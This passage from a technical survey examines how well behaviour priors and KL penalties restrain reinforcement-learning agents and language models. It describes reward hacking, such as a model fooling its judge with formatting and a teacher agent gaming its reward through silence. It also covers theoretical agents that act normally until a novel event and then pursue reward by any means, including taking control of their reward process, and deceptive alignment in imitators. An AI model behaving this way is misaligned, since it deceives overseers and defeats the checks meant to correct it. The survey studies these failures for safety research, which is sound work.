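Setting a minimum variance prevents such numerical failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Beside the pond, the prior's average action is a poor guess, and a constant variance still pulls the robot towards it as strongly as towards a well-supported one. Rudner and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for randomness while fitting the prior, and tried combining several networks, but neither method reliably prevented the variance from collapsing.

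The remedy is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action by comparing the current state with every recorded state. Its predictions are narrow near the recorded states and widen to a broad default farther away. In a simple version with one recorded state and a default variance of 1, the variance at distance d from that state is 1 − exp(−d²). The penalty term for acting one unit away from the mean then falls with distance, from about 50 at d = 0.1 to 0.8 at d = 1 and 0.5 at d = 2.

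In the door task, the agent received a reward only for success, and the prior came from 25 demonstrations. With the Gaussian process, the agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, about a quarter of the steps the strongest earlier method needed. A further test compared several priors with the same average actions but different variances. The agent succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but at most 20% of the time with the variances from neural networks. This is strong evidence that the variance caused the difference.

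Good variances also reduced the need for data. On a simulated running task, a Gaussian process fitted to one demonstration worked as well as one fitted to 15. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, since it compares each new state with all the recorded ones. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

Priors over separate actions have a milder form of the problem. If π<sub>0</sub> assigns 99.9% probability to turning left at a junction nobody filmed and 0.1% to turning right, a robot that always turns right incurs a penalty of β log 1,000, or 6.9β, compared with only 3.0β for always driving through the flowerbed.

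All these results measure success at the agent's own task. A wide prior helps the agent succeed because it hardly restricts what the agent does, but this also means it does little to prevent harm. For example, if rare orchids grow beside the pond, a Gaussian process with no data nearby will barely discourage the robot from crushing them.

### Deciding when to ignore a prior

An agent can learn from its reward when to ignore the prior, instead of weakening the prior where data are scarce. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this with Adaptive Policy Composition, which has one controller for each set of demonstrations and one that starts with no prior. The controllers with priors use Parrot, Singh and colleagues' method for turning random numbers into commonly demonstrated actions.

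At each step, a selector estimates how much task reward each controller would earn from the current state. It chooses controller i with probability proportional to exp(V<sub>i</sub>/η), where V<sub>i</sub> is that estimate and η sets how often the selector tries controllers with lower estimates. Parrot's function is reversible, so the system can convert any action into each controller's terms and train all of them on every step. Without this sharing, the selector can keep choosing a prior that gives a good start over a controller that would eventually do better.

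Rietz and colleagues tested Adaptive Policy Composition in a maze with four possible goals. They gave the agent demonstrations for one goal and trained it to reach each of the others. Its success rate reached 100% after about 500,000 steps, sooner than that of an agent that learned without demonstrations. After 1.5 million steps, an agent trained to keep assigning high probability to the demonstrated actions succeeded 7% of the time, and Parrot's success rate was 0%. Parrot can in theory produce any behaviour, but in practice it could not overcome a prior that led to the wrong goal.

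The method also worked with imperfect human data. Given about 30,000 recorded steps of a person playing a car racing game, it reached the best performance after roughly 30,000 steps of its own, while learning without demonstrations took about 250,000. Parrot ended only slightly above the person's average score. When the demonstrations fit the task, however, Parrot learned fastest, because Adaptive Policy Composition first had to learn that the prior was useful. The results come from three runs of each method.

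This way of judging a prior works for the maze but not for the flowerbed. Suppose a controller with a prior learned to go round the bed, with a value of −8, and the controller without a prior learned to cross it, with a value of −4. At η = 4, the selector crosses 73% of the time, whereas a KL penalty with β = 4 limited crossing to 12.5%. Avoiding the flowers lowers the reward, so the selector counts it as a mismatch between the prior and the task.

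### From Boston to Singapore

A more realistic test of transfer is to adapt human driving habits to another country. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cloned a prior from 3,200 recorded scenes in Boston. They then adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the left rather than the right, without training on any recordings of Singapore drivers.

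They built a simulator from Singapore's road map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and generated 25,600 starting scenes. The agent began as a copy of the Boston prior and trained by self-play for a billion steps. Its reward was +1 for reaching its destination and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A forward KL penalty with a weight of 0.08 discouraged it from dropping Boston habits.

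| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers, 3,200 scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Boston prior adapted by self-play | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore driving, replayed | 88% | 0.806 |

Results for the adapted policies are given as a range because Wang and colleagues saved several during training. Those that reached more destinations drove slightly less like the recordings. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The share of all drives that failed with the car leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

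Both the prior and the local map were necessary. Without the prior, agents trained by self-play in Singapore reached nearly every destination but moved less like humans. Self-play in Boston gave much smaller gains when the researchers tested the agents in Singapore. Adding Singapore demonstrations to the full procedure improved results only modestly.

In one scene from the reverse experiment, a clone of Singapore drivers kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car after 3.6 seconds. After self-play on Boston's map, all four cars in the scene kept right and arrived safely. Wrong-side driving leads to collisions, so the reward could correct it. The prior preserved humanlike speeds and accelerations, which the reward did not measure.

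A habit that offends local drivers without causing a collision would get no such correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map cannot capture much of a city's driving culture. They also tested the adapted cars mainly in traffic made up of copies of the same cars, so the main results don't show how Singapore's drivers would react to them.

### When is a task related enough?

Demonstrations of one task may not help an agent learn another, even when the two tasks look similar. Rietz and colleagues used demonstrations of various kitchen tasks to train a robot arm to open a microwave. Neither the shape of the movements nor the apparent similarity of the tasks predicted which demonstrations would help.

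A better starting point is the set of situations that the new task shares with the human demonstrations. The important situations are those the agent visits after training, since its reward may gradually lead it away from where people went. A designer can run the trained robot in simulation and count how many of its steps have similar examples in the film. If 30 of 100 steps have none, the prior's accuracy on filmed walks is evidence only about the other 70.

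People's reasons for acting must also apply to the new task. A robot that clears snow from the park encounters the same paths and drifts as the walkers, but they avoid deep snow because it is hard to walk through, while the robot's job is to drive into it. By contrast, drivers in Boston and Singapore keep to opposite sides of the road for the same reason, to avoid oncoming cars, so self-play could adapt the habit. The designer can look for the reason by changing one thing at a time, such as by removing the kerb from a simulated flowerbed and asking people whether they would still go round.

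Some unfamiliar situations will remain, so the prior also needs to signal where it lacks evidence. A designer could test this by leaving one corner of the park out of the training data and checking that the prior's predictions become wider there. The robot then needs a rule for using the signal, such as slowing down and asking someone. Without one, the reward determines what the robot does wherever the prior is wide, which gives the robot an incentive to enter those areas if it can get more reward there.

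## How much optimisation can a behaviour prior restrain?

A behaviour prior deters an agent from an unlikely act only if the KL penalty exceeds the extra reward from the act. Suppose the prior gives an act a probability of 0.001. An agent that always takes it has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 units of reward, however much harm the act does.

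The penalty is much smaller if the robot performs the act only occasionally. Performing it at 1 opportunity in 100, ten times the prior's rate, incurs a penalty of only 0.014 nats per opportunity. The agent may also incur the penalty only once for a long departure from the prior, as it does when it first steps into the flowerbed.

A stronger optimiser is better at finding actions whose reward outweighs the penalty for departing from the behaviour prior. A delivery robot in a small park may have few such actions available, but an agent that can plan over months and use many tools has far more, and one may be enough to make the prior fail as a restraint.

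### What an imitator cannot rule out

The probability of 0.001 may not even come from people, because a fitted prior also gives some probability to acts that nobody would ever take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue in four steps that a capable agent could exploit this:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to leave some probability on acts that the demonstrators would never take, because it lacks the evidence to exclude them.
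2. An agent trained on reward can find those acts and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator treats simple explanations as more likely, so it gives simple behaviour a relatively large share of the leftover probability.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences do not combine as distances do. If the gate is a mile from the pond and the pond is a mile from the house, the gate and the house are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-line example, in which τ is the demonstrators' true policy and ε is any small number:

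- Under τ, people never take the act. The prior π<sub>0</sub> gives it a probability of ε/2, and the agent's policy π is identical to π<sub>0</sub>.
- Then KL(τ ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) is less than ε and KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) is zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

For instance, if people never walk over picnic blankets and the prior gives walking over one a probability of 0.5%, the prior is only 0.005 nats from people's behaviour. A robot that follows the prior exactly will still drive over one blanket in 200.

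Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour. The imitator gives each explanation a starting weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful prediction.

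If the park film contains no snow, two explanations predict it equally well. One is that people walk the same way in all weather. The other is that they walk this way until the first snowfall and then do whatever maximises the robot's delivery score. The second is absurd, but more summer film cannot reduce its weight relative to the first, because both predict that film equally well. It has less weight only because it requires a longer program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, they reduce its weight by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

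An agent could therefore behave normally until it snows and then pursue its score by any means. The switch would add at most 20 log 2, or about 14 nats, to its divergence from the prior, however long the agent continued afterwards. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 1.4 units of reward. If each delivery earns one unit, two extra deliveries would outweigh this penalty.

The theorem states this for any unprecedented event E, meaning one that has not happened before. Let h be the agent's history when E happens, and let v be any score below the best it could expect from then on. Then some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

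KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v π<sub>0</sub>(h))] / log 2.

K is Kolmogorov complexity in bits, U is the function the agent maximises, and π<sub>0</sub>(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history h. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible policies. For 20 bits, this formula gives a limit of about 29 nats, which is looser than in the snow example. Neither limit depends on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent acts.

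More demonstrations help very little. As simple events happen, those yet to happen take longer to describe, which raises K(E) and therefore the penalty for exploiting them. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function, log log t, rises only from 1.9 to 3.0 as t goes from a thousand to a billion. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

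The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can be close to the prior, but not that training would find one. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful. This would be the case if, for example, the agent could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of the process that assigns it. A delivery robot that can only steer cannot take control of that process.

Real priors also differ from the ideal imitator, and some are overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Correcting that overconfidence reduces the agent's penalty for unusual acts.

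Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL divergence is an unusually bad measure. If the prior gives an action zero probability, any finite KL limit prevents the agent from taking it. They prove that a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, works worse even with a perfect prior. The agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest reward, however strange they are.

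### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate model rated the reply. Mixtral was also the prior for what a teacher would write.

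A fixed penalty weight was hard to choose. A low weight didn't restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high weight kept it from learning at all. The researchers instead gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because empty replies counted as neutral. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because after several silent turns, more silence was likely under Mixtral itself. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget trying to force silence but could not do so every time.

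Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make almost certain a whole pattern of behaviour that has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 under the prior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour diverged further from that of real people than from the prior that models them.

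The results support the first, second and fourth steps of the argument, since the prior left room for a simple behaviour unlike a human's and training amplified it. They do not support the third step, because earning a high reward is not what makes silence simple. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and nothing it did was catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward, so the results cover only agents that optimised successfully.

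With the same total budget, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because a long conversation spreads the divergence from one early change over many tokens.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Language models are the largest use of a prior learned from human behaviour. Pretraining is behaviour cloning applied to writing, because the model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Engineers usually then train the model on examples of good answers and keep the result as the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists this policy's contributions as fluency, following instructions and a sense of which responses are reasonable.

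In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

Training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this with two reward functions, one representing the real goal and the other a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the original model's answers. Cohen and colleagues summarise the results as showing over-optimisation, in which training on the proxy first raised the real reward and then lowered it as the model moved further from the original.

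A penalty for departing from the behaviour prior does not reliably stop a model from exploiting its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained to score well with a weak judge, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge, the model exploited the weak one to a similar extent at every weight. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty.

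A KL penalty was more useful in other experiments. In *Tulu 3* (2024), models trained with lower penalties diverged more from their starting point and typically had lower average scores, although in one comparison the model that diverged most scored best. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with another model as judge. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

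### How recent training uses the penalty

Many teams now train reasoning models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *DAPO* (2025) dropped the KL penalty here, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. In *Olmo 3* (2025), divergence from the reference grew gradually during training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) uses a method without the penalty as its representative example.

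Where teams keep the penalty, they may set it very low. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used a weight of 0.001. *Euston* (2026) used the same weight to train a model that judges whether mathematical statements are true, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In the simple formula, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would then incur a penalty of about 0.014. Real training systems compute and average the penalty in different ways, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found affects performance, but a penalty this small leaves the model a great deal of freedom to depart from the reference.

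Removing the penalty can make a model worse even when the reward is accurate. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty did better on reasoning tasks but worse on general benchmarks, because it forgot earlier knowledge. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training collapsed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. But that penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself, so it stabilised training without preserving anything learned from people.

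Huang and colleagues also used a reference from the agent's own training, penalising a mathematics model for moving away from its best version, saved just before its test scores began to fall. Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. They got better results by adding a correct answer from the reference to each batch of attempts, so that the model kept training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing.

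These studies mostly use the penalty to stabilise training or preserve skills, and do not test whether it also preserves norms that the reward leaves out. Dropping the penalty makes more sense when a program can check the answer, because such a reward has fewer errors to exploit than a learned one. But an agent that works with files and tools can reach a correct answer by means that people would object to, and checking only the answer does not discourage this.

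### Rare but enormous errors

Staying very close to the prior does not guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the prior, while providing no more true value than the prior.

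For example, suppose that under the prior, the reward function's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An agent that raises this probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the prior is about 0.08 nats when t = 1,000 and only about 0.00015 nats when t = 1,000,000. The agent behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally does something that the reward function vastly overrates. With t = 1,000,000, an inspector who checked a few thousand of its actions would probably see nothing wrong.

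If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language, and their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models scored far too highly. An agent that produced the best such text 1% of the time would diverge from its prior by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so large a divergence. But they expect that real errors depend on true value, and that future reward functions may have heavier tails. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out this particular failure.

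### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The agent ranks the actions possible under the prior by expected reward, then picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their probability under the prior. At q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ π<sub>0</sub>(a)/q, where Q is the quantilizer's policy. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

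Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π<sub>0</sub>(a) c(a).

Sampling from the best tenth multiplies expected harm by at most ten, even if nobody has told the agent what counts as harm. According to MIRI, no other method gets more reward under the same kind of limit.

A quantilizer can limit rare acts much more than a KL penalty does. Suppose an act has a probability of 0.001 under the prior and earns one unit more reward than the alternative. At β = 0.1, the best KL-regularised policy takes it about 96% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most 1% of the time. The quantilizer can be worse at limiting common harms. In the park, the 5% of walks that cross the flowerbed make up half of the fastest tenth, so the quantilizer crosses it 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% under a KL penalty with β = 4.

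The limit applies to each choice, so if the robot quantilizes three successive decisions separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Choosing a whole route at once avoids this, but requires generating and scoring whole routes. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. It works when the missing part is mostly harm. Suppose instead that half the walkers stop to help a lost child, which earns 100 points, and the other half rush past and knock someone over, which loses 100, and that the proxy counts neither. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless overall, but the fastest tenth all knock someone over. Carey proves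 that if the missing part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games with misleading rewards. One reward, for a simulated hopping robot, measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, trained by cloning only the best-scoring recordings, did better than the pure optimiser in all three games. They did substantially better than agents that cloned all the recordings in the hopping game at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee in only one game, which was one of those two, and this suggests that errors in cloning can outweigh the guarantee.

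Quantilizers also give up performance. If only one in a million of the prior's plans would succeed, q must be about one in a million, and the limit on expected harm rises to about a million times the prior's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where that planning would be harmless.

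### Penalising the places an agent reaches

Small deviations from the prior can add up and take an agent to states far from those people reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the prior, but over time the patient's blood sugar can leave the healthy range.

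Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise divergence between occupancy measures, written μ, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, counting later steps less. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ<sub>π</sub> ‖ μ<sub>0</sub>) = E<sub>π</sub>[μ<sub>π</sub>/μ<sub>0</sub> − 1],

where E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the agent does. It rises much faster for rare behaviour. Always taking an act with a probability of 0.001 in a single decision gives a KL divergence of 6.9 but a chi-squared divergence of 999.

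The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the prior visits. Measure each gain over the prior in standard deviations of that reward under the prior. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent may have done worse than the prior. A designer can therefore use the formula to identify when an improvement is certain, but it doesn't guarantee that one is possible. Using it also requires an estimate of r, so someone has to judge the true reward on at least a sample of behaviour.

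Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, self-driving cars received a proxy reward for average speed, and without a penalty they blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could go faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Prior alone | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
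| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the worst outcomes in every task, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks the agent performed only about as well as the prior. The occupancy penalty allowed clearer improvements. These results use the best weight for each penalty, chosen by true reward, which a designer often can't measure. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, so only the switch to chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

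An occupancy penalty is less suitable when the agent's task takes it somewhere people did not go. The house the delivery robot must reach lies outside the filmed area, so going there counts as a departure from human behaviour. If the prior gives that place a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite. The designer would have to apply the penalty only to features that the robot's task shares with what the people were doing, such as whether the route crosses flowers.

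### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that doesn't refer to a prior at all. They argue that exploitable errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its score, as when extra brackets fool a judge. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is how steeply it changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours broad regions of high reward over narrow ones.

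In the school mathematics test with a model as judge, gradient regularisation gave a true accuracy of 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. On general instructions, a larger model beat a set of reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong, and the flowerbed may be such a region. The reward for speed measures the robot's journey time accurately and hardly changes if the robot crosses a little further to the left. The shape of the reward does not show that it leaves out the flowers, so this method cannot replace the information about people that a prior provides.

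### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the prior itself, using an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. The imitator keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

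Suppose three explanations assign crossing an unfamiliar flowerbed probabilities of 0%, 5% and 20%, and going round it 100%, 95% and 80%. The imitator never crosses, goes round 80% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%.

The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, provided the true explanation is among those it keeps. So KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ), where π is the agent's policy, π<sub>0</sub> the imitator's and τ people's, and any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from people. No finite limit allows an action that people would never take, because the imitator gives it zero probability. The agent can no longer exploit rare new events, because the imitator asks for help when plausible explanations disagree.

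The guarantee is still relative to the demonstrators, so it does not rule out harm that some of them cause. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent an agent from finding very good solutions that no person would try.

Asking for help takes people's time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite, so requests become rare, though possibly slowly. For example, a probability of t<sup>−0.4</sup> at step t satisfies this condition, but the imitator would still make about 6,600 requests in its first million steps.

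Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator, because it has to compare every computable explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important explanations.

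## Would it be safer to imitate people and not optimise at all?

Imitating people without optimising would probably be safer, because nothing would search for the high-scoring actions that a behaviour prior fails to rule out. KL-regularised training approaches pure imitation as the penalty weight β grows and the reward stops mattering.

If the delivery robot only imitated people, it would follow the walkers to the bus stop, since only its reward sent it to the house. A designer who wants an imitator to deliver parcels has to film people delivering them.

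### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If people did gain such control, very few of them would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
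4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

Better training makes a reward-seeking agent better at getting reward by whatever means work, while it makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts that imitation will lead to catastrophe has to justify every step in the predicted chain of events.

The first premise has drawn the most direct criticism. When Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Matthew agreed that imitation is probably safe but found the argument weak. Matthew objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what people would do with that power.

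A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in gaining more once they are comfortable. Someone who received $10 million would be more likely to put it in an investment fund than to take big risks for $10 trillion. Matthew would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people, given the chance, took the $10 trillion without broad consent.

The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, because many people might seize power but hardly anyone wants everybody dead. Matthew expects imitators to be safe mainly because they will not be powerful enough to take over, and that safety disappears if engineers make them more powerful.

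### A planner simpler than a person

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger raised the worry that an imitator could learn to plan better than the people it copies. To predict people well, it has to model how they plan. Ideal planning is often simpler to describe than human planning, which has many shortcuts and limits. A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore learn ideal planning instead, perhaps by leaving out the limit on how far ahead a person looks. An ideal planner might try to gain control over humanity, because control helps with almost any goal.

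Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings would count heavily against this explanation, because people who want to catch a bus don't take over the bus company to make sure of it. Suppose the ideal-planner explanation starts out 1,000 times more probable than the human-like one because it is simpler, but makes each recorded choice half as probable. After 10 choices the two explanations are about equally probable, and after 30 the human-like one is about a million times more probable.

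People may happen to act ideally in a few situations. But a model in which they always plan like humans is simpler than one in which they plan ideally in those situations and like humans everywhere else.

This is a good answer for a fully trained imitator that has seen plenty of revealing choices. It is less reassuring about a neural network partway through training, which might learn that people plan before it learns how their planning is limited. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced algorithm to correct such an error if a small change would make its predictions more accurate, but this can only happen once the error affects those predictions. An ideal planner with too little computing time to find a way to take over might act much like a person during training, then act differently once engineers gave it more time.

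### Goal-seeking inside a predictor

Another worry is that accurate prediction itself requires a system that pursues goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a good predictor must choose what to pay attention to. Those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately, which more computers and more control over the world would help to achieve.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the part of the system making these choices has no evidence that they affect the outside world. Its choices have only changed later steps of the same calculation, and its job ends when the prediction comes out. It may have a lot of information about Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But to plan a takeover, it would also need a rule connecting its choices to a particular computer on Earth. A model of the world without that rule is simpler and explains all its past experience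 equally well.

The reply depends on the calculation staying isolated, but a calculation could in principle affect the world by disturbing the hardware it runs on. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely to happen by accident, since engineers build computers to prevent it, and the system has no reason to try it deliberately if it has never seen it happen.

In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related point that a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. Suppose an imitator simulates a manager who is planning to have computers built. The plan involves sending emails and paying suppliers, and no computers get built unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. If the imitator has an email account, it may well send the emails, because the manager would. The distinction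 therefore protects only against plans the manager would not carry out.

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, discusses another of Yudkowsky's arguments, which compares the imitator to an alien actress playing a human. The imitator has to assign a probability to every action the person might have chosen, while the person only has to choose one. This can be harder, so the imitator may need to be more intelligent than the person. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks engineers can make prediction easier, for example by giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity. If the information given to the imitator fully determined the action, predicting the person would be no harder than simulating them.

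Wyeth believes there is some safe way to imitate people, but suspects that ordinary training of very large neural networks will not produce it. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation in general, though they too put less trust in arguments that depend on the design of the network.

### Pretending to imitate

A network could also imitate people during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter consider, the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner recognises that it is in training and has the network imitate people so that training will leave its goal unchanged, then pursues that goal after deployment. An honest imitator and a deceptive one could fit the same recordings equally well.

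Cohen and Hutter first object that the original examples came from reinforcement learning, where what happens after an agent's next update can matter to its goals. An imitator's training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, so the planner needn't represent what happens afterwards.

They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve the answer, which they say a rock could do. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something that always approves, or to reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music, and gradually gets worse at music if engineers continue training it on pictures alone.

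This second reply is strongest if separate parts of the network predict people and pursue the hidden goal. If the same planning ability does both, it helps the predictions, so training is less likely to remove it. Cohen and Hutter expect the hidden goal to fade even then, but they say that shared parameters complicate their argument and that it is not decisive. They offer no experiments, and they note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen. Deceptive imitation therefore remains possible, and there is no good estimate of how likely it is.

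### When a machine cannot match a person

Even if imitation is safe, it may not be very useful. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that a system which "never does anything you wouldn't do" would avoid most catastrophes, for reasons that are easy to understand. But machines and people have different abilities, so a machine often cannot do what the person did.

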